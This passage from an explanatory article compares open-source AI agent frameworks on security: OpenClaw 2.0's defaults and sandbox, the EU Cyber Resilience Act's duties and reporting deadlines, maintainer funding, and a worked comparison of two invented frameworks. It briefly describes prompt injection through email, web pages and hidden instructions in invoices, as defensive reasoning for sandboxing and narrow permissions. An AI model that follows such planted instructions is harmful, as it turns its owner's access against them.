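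Anyone can run the tool on a public repository to quickly spot a missing security policy or an unprotected main branch. But the evidence is too weak to justify preferring a framework that scores 7 over one that scores 6.

### Default settings

Default settings are a better basis for choosing a framework, because many owners never change them and their effects are easy to test. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed protections and found the best evidence for established secure-design practices. A user can install a framework on a spare machine with no real accounts, accept every suggested setting, and check who can connect, what runs without approval and which files the agent can read.

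OpenClaw 2.0 gets a mixed result. Its sandbox and approval prompts are still off by default because, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, it is a personal assistant for one trusted operator. A company that wants stricter settings has to turn them on.

That reason makes sense if the assistant only handles its owner's files. Once it reads email or web pages, the risk of prompt injection is a good argument for having the sandbox on.

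OpenClaw's standard sandbox container has no network access and a read-only system, so a script that downloads data won't work until the owner loosens the settings. New users might find this frustrating and turn the sandbox off. Even when the sandbox is on, the Gateway runs outside it, as OpenClaw documented in May 2026.

Version 2.0 also lets several people share a session. The session's owner or an administrator decides whether each person can read, suggest changes, write drafts or take part directly. The project describes these roles as "collaboration guardrails", and Pogorelec reported that the developers don't regard them as a security boundary. According to OpenClaw's documentation, this is because anyone who can message an agent with tools can use the agent's access. A company that wants to keep sales staff away from its payroll agent therefore needs two Gateways, preferably on separate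 machines or under separate system accounts.

One default has become safer. The guided setup now stops a network installation that would leave OpenClaw reachable without a login.

Owners can check their installation with two commands. `openclaw sandbox explain` shows where the agent's commands will run, and `openclaw security audit` flags risky settings. Both are worth running after every large update, since an update can change a default.

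### Who is answerable

If a free framework fails, its users often have nobody to hold responsible. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of software and connected devices, puts most of its duties on companies that sell products. Most of these duties begin on December 11, 2027.

| Role | Who has it | Main duties | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A person or company that sells a framework, or a product containing one | Assess risks, check components, fix vulnerabilities and provide a contact | Since September 11, 2026 |
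| Open-source steward | An organization, such as a foundation, that gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use | Keep a documented security policy and show it to authorities on request | From December 11, 2027 |
| Individual maintainer | A person who publishes a framework for free and doesn't make money from it | None | None |
| Contributor | A person who sends code to a project that someone else controls | None | None |

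The law, as published on EUR-Lex, requires a manufacturer to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. The manufacturer's contact point can't consist only of automated tools. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component has to tell the component's maintainers and share any fix it has written.

Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the European Commission published in July, explains that a company building a product on a free, open-source framework doesn't become responsible for the framework's own compliance with the Act. The company must still check the framework and make sure that the finished product complies. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it shows how the Commission reads the law.

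A free framework can count as a commercial product if it helps its publisher make money from other services, or if users have to provide personal data for purposes unrelated to making the software work securely. Offering optional paid support separately doesn't make it commercial. A company that publishes both a free and a paid version has a steward's duties for the free one, but an individual who does the same does not.

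Prighter's *Chapter 2*, a copy of this part of the law, describes a policy for stewards that encourages secure development and effective handling of vulnerabilities. Manufacturers have to do far more. OpenClaw's planned foundation might count as a steward, depending on how it supports the project, but a foundation wouldn't necessarily guarantee fixes by a certain date.

#### The reporting duty

Manufacturers already have to report severe security incidents and attacks that exploit a vulnerability in their product. They don't have to report flaws that nobody has exploited. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about an attack or incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available or, for an incident, within a month of the fuller notice. Manufacturers also have to inform affected users.

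A malicious release can count as a severe incident. If a company's product had installed the October release of LiteLLM on customers' computers, the company would probably have had to send its first warning within a day of finding out.

Reports go through an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the platform opened on September 11. The reporting duty includes products already on sale. As of mid-October, the platform didn't yet accept voluntary reports, and manufacturers had to fill in the forms by hand because automated systems couldn't connect to it. ENISA upgraded the platform on November 4, according to its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*.

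Enforcement is less certain. ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* says the law's fines seem to apply only from December 2027. The law's original wording is wrong about whether stewards can be fined, but the July 2025 text corrects it.

### Who pays for upkeep

The law's exemption spares volunteers paperwork but doesn't pay for their time. curl's six security volunteers get no salary for assessing reports, and OpenClaw's audit came through a program backed by OpenAI. Both depend on people or companies that could withdraw their support at any time.

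Each user has little work to do if users share it. Sorting 15 reports a day takes about eight hours under the earlier assumptions, or 2,920 hours a year. If 50 companies that rely on a framework split the work evenly, each would contribute about 58 hours a year, roughly a week and a half of one employee's time. Sharing is hard to arrange because each company benefits even if it leaves the work to the others.

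Under EU law, a company's financial support doesn't by itself turn an open-source project into a commercial product. According to European Commission guidance, a donation link doesn't either, even if donations exceed the project's costs. The Commission can also set up voluntary security certificates for open-source software, which users, manufacturers or public authorities could pay for.

A user should find out who pays the maintainers, for how long, and whether the money covers sorting reports and writing fixes. A company that pays for an audit should also set aside money for repairs, because otherwise the audit mainly gives the maintainers more work.

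### A comparison of two frameworks

Suppose a company is choosing between two invented frameworks, Alder and Birch. In the past year, Alder published 300 advisories and fixed the flaws in a median of five days. Birch published three advisories and has no security contact.

As with any advisory counts, these don't show which framework has fewer flaws left. If we ignore flaws added during the year, the possibilities look like this:

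| Framework | Share of flaws found | Total flaws | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 90% | 333 | 33 |
| Alder | 50% | 600 | 300 |
| Birch | 30% | 10 | 7 |
| Birch | 1% | 300 | 297 |

Alder is still the better first choice because anyone who finds a flaw can report it privately, and users will usually have a fix within a week. Someone who finds a flaw in Birch has to search for a person to tell, and may give up or publish the flaw before a fix exists.

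But Alder is a good choice only for a company that installs its fixes. With *n* advisories a year and an average wait of *w* days before the company installs each fix, the average number of published flaws open in its installation is

n × w / 365

If the company updates on a regular schedule, the average wait is half the time between updates.

| Time between updates | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
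| One day | 0.4 | Under 0.01 |
| One week | 2.9 | 0.03 |
| 30 days | 12 | 0.1 |
| Six months | 75 | 0.8 |

A company that updates twice a year would have an average of 75 published flaws in its copy of Alder, each with an advisory that helps attackers. Some would be minor or in parts the company doesn't use, and a private network would block many attacks. Even so, a company that can't update at least weekly should probably not choose Alder, unless Alder has a long-term version that needs fewer fixes.

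Other facts could also reverse the choice.

| What the company learns | Why it favors Birch |
|---|---|
| Alder has another 200 valid reports that it hasn't fixed | The five-day median describes only the flaws that Alder fixed |
| Most of Alder's advisories repeat the same few mistakes | The maintainers may be fixing symptoms and leaving the causes |
| Alder had a malicious release and can't explain it | Attackers may still control the route by which fixes arrive |
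| Birch is small, has no shell access and did well in two recent audits | Three advisories may be most of what there was to find |
| Birch adds a security contact two days after a request | The missing contact was probably an oversight |

The first of these would change the median. With 500 reports in total, the median would be about the fix time of the 250th-fastest report, not the 150th.

The last one is the easiest to test. The company can ask Birch's maintainers to add a private address for security reports and see how they respond. If nobody answers within two weeks, a security report might go unanswered too.

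### When to choose something else

A closed product can be the better option for a company with nobody to read advisories and install updates. If the company runs the product on its own machines, the seller will have a manufacturer's duties under EU law. With a hosted service, the provider installs the fixes, but software that runs only on the provider's machines usually falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act, as Orrick notes. The customer should therefore get repair times and prompt notice of break-ins written into the contract. The customer also cannot inspect the code, and closed code has hidden flaws too, as the old bugs recently found in Windows show.

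A small self-written tool makes sense when the owner can list everything it needs to do. For example, a short program could file invoices by downloading attachments from one mailbox, using a model to pick a category for each, and moving each file to one of ten folders. The program needs no shell access and no permission to send email. If an invoice contains hidden instructions and the model follows them, the likely harm is a file in the wrong folder.

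The owner of such a tool is its only maintainer. Nobody else will report its flaws, and the library that reads the attachments still needs security updates. Owners also tend to add features, and a tool with web browsing, outgoing email and a shell has most of the risks of an agent framework, without the outside reviewers that a public project can attract.
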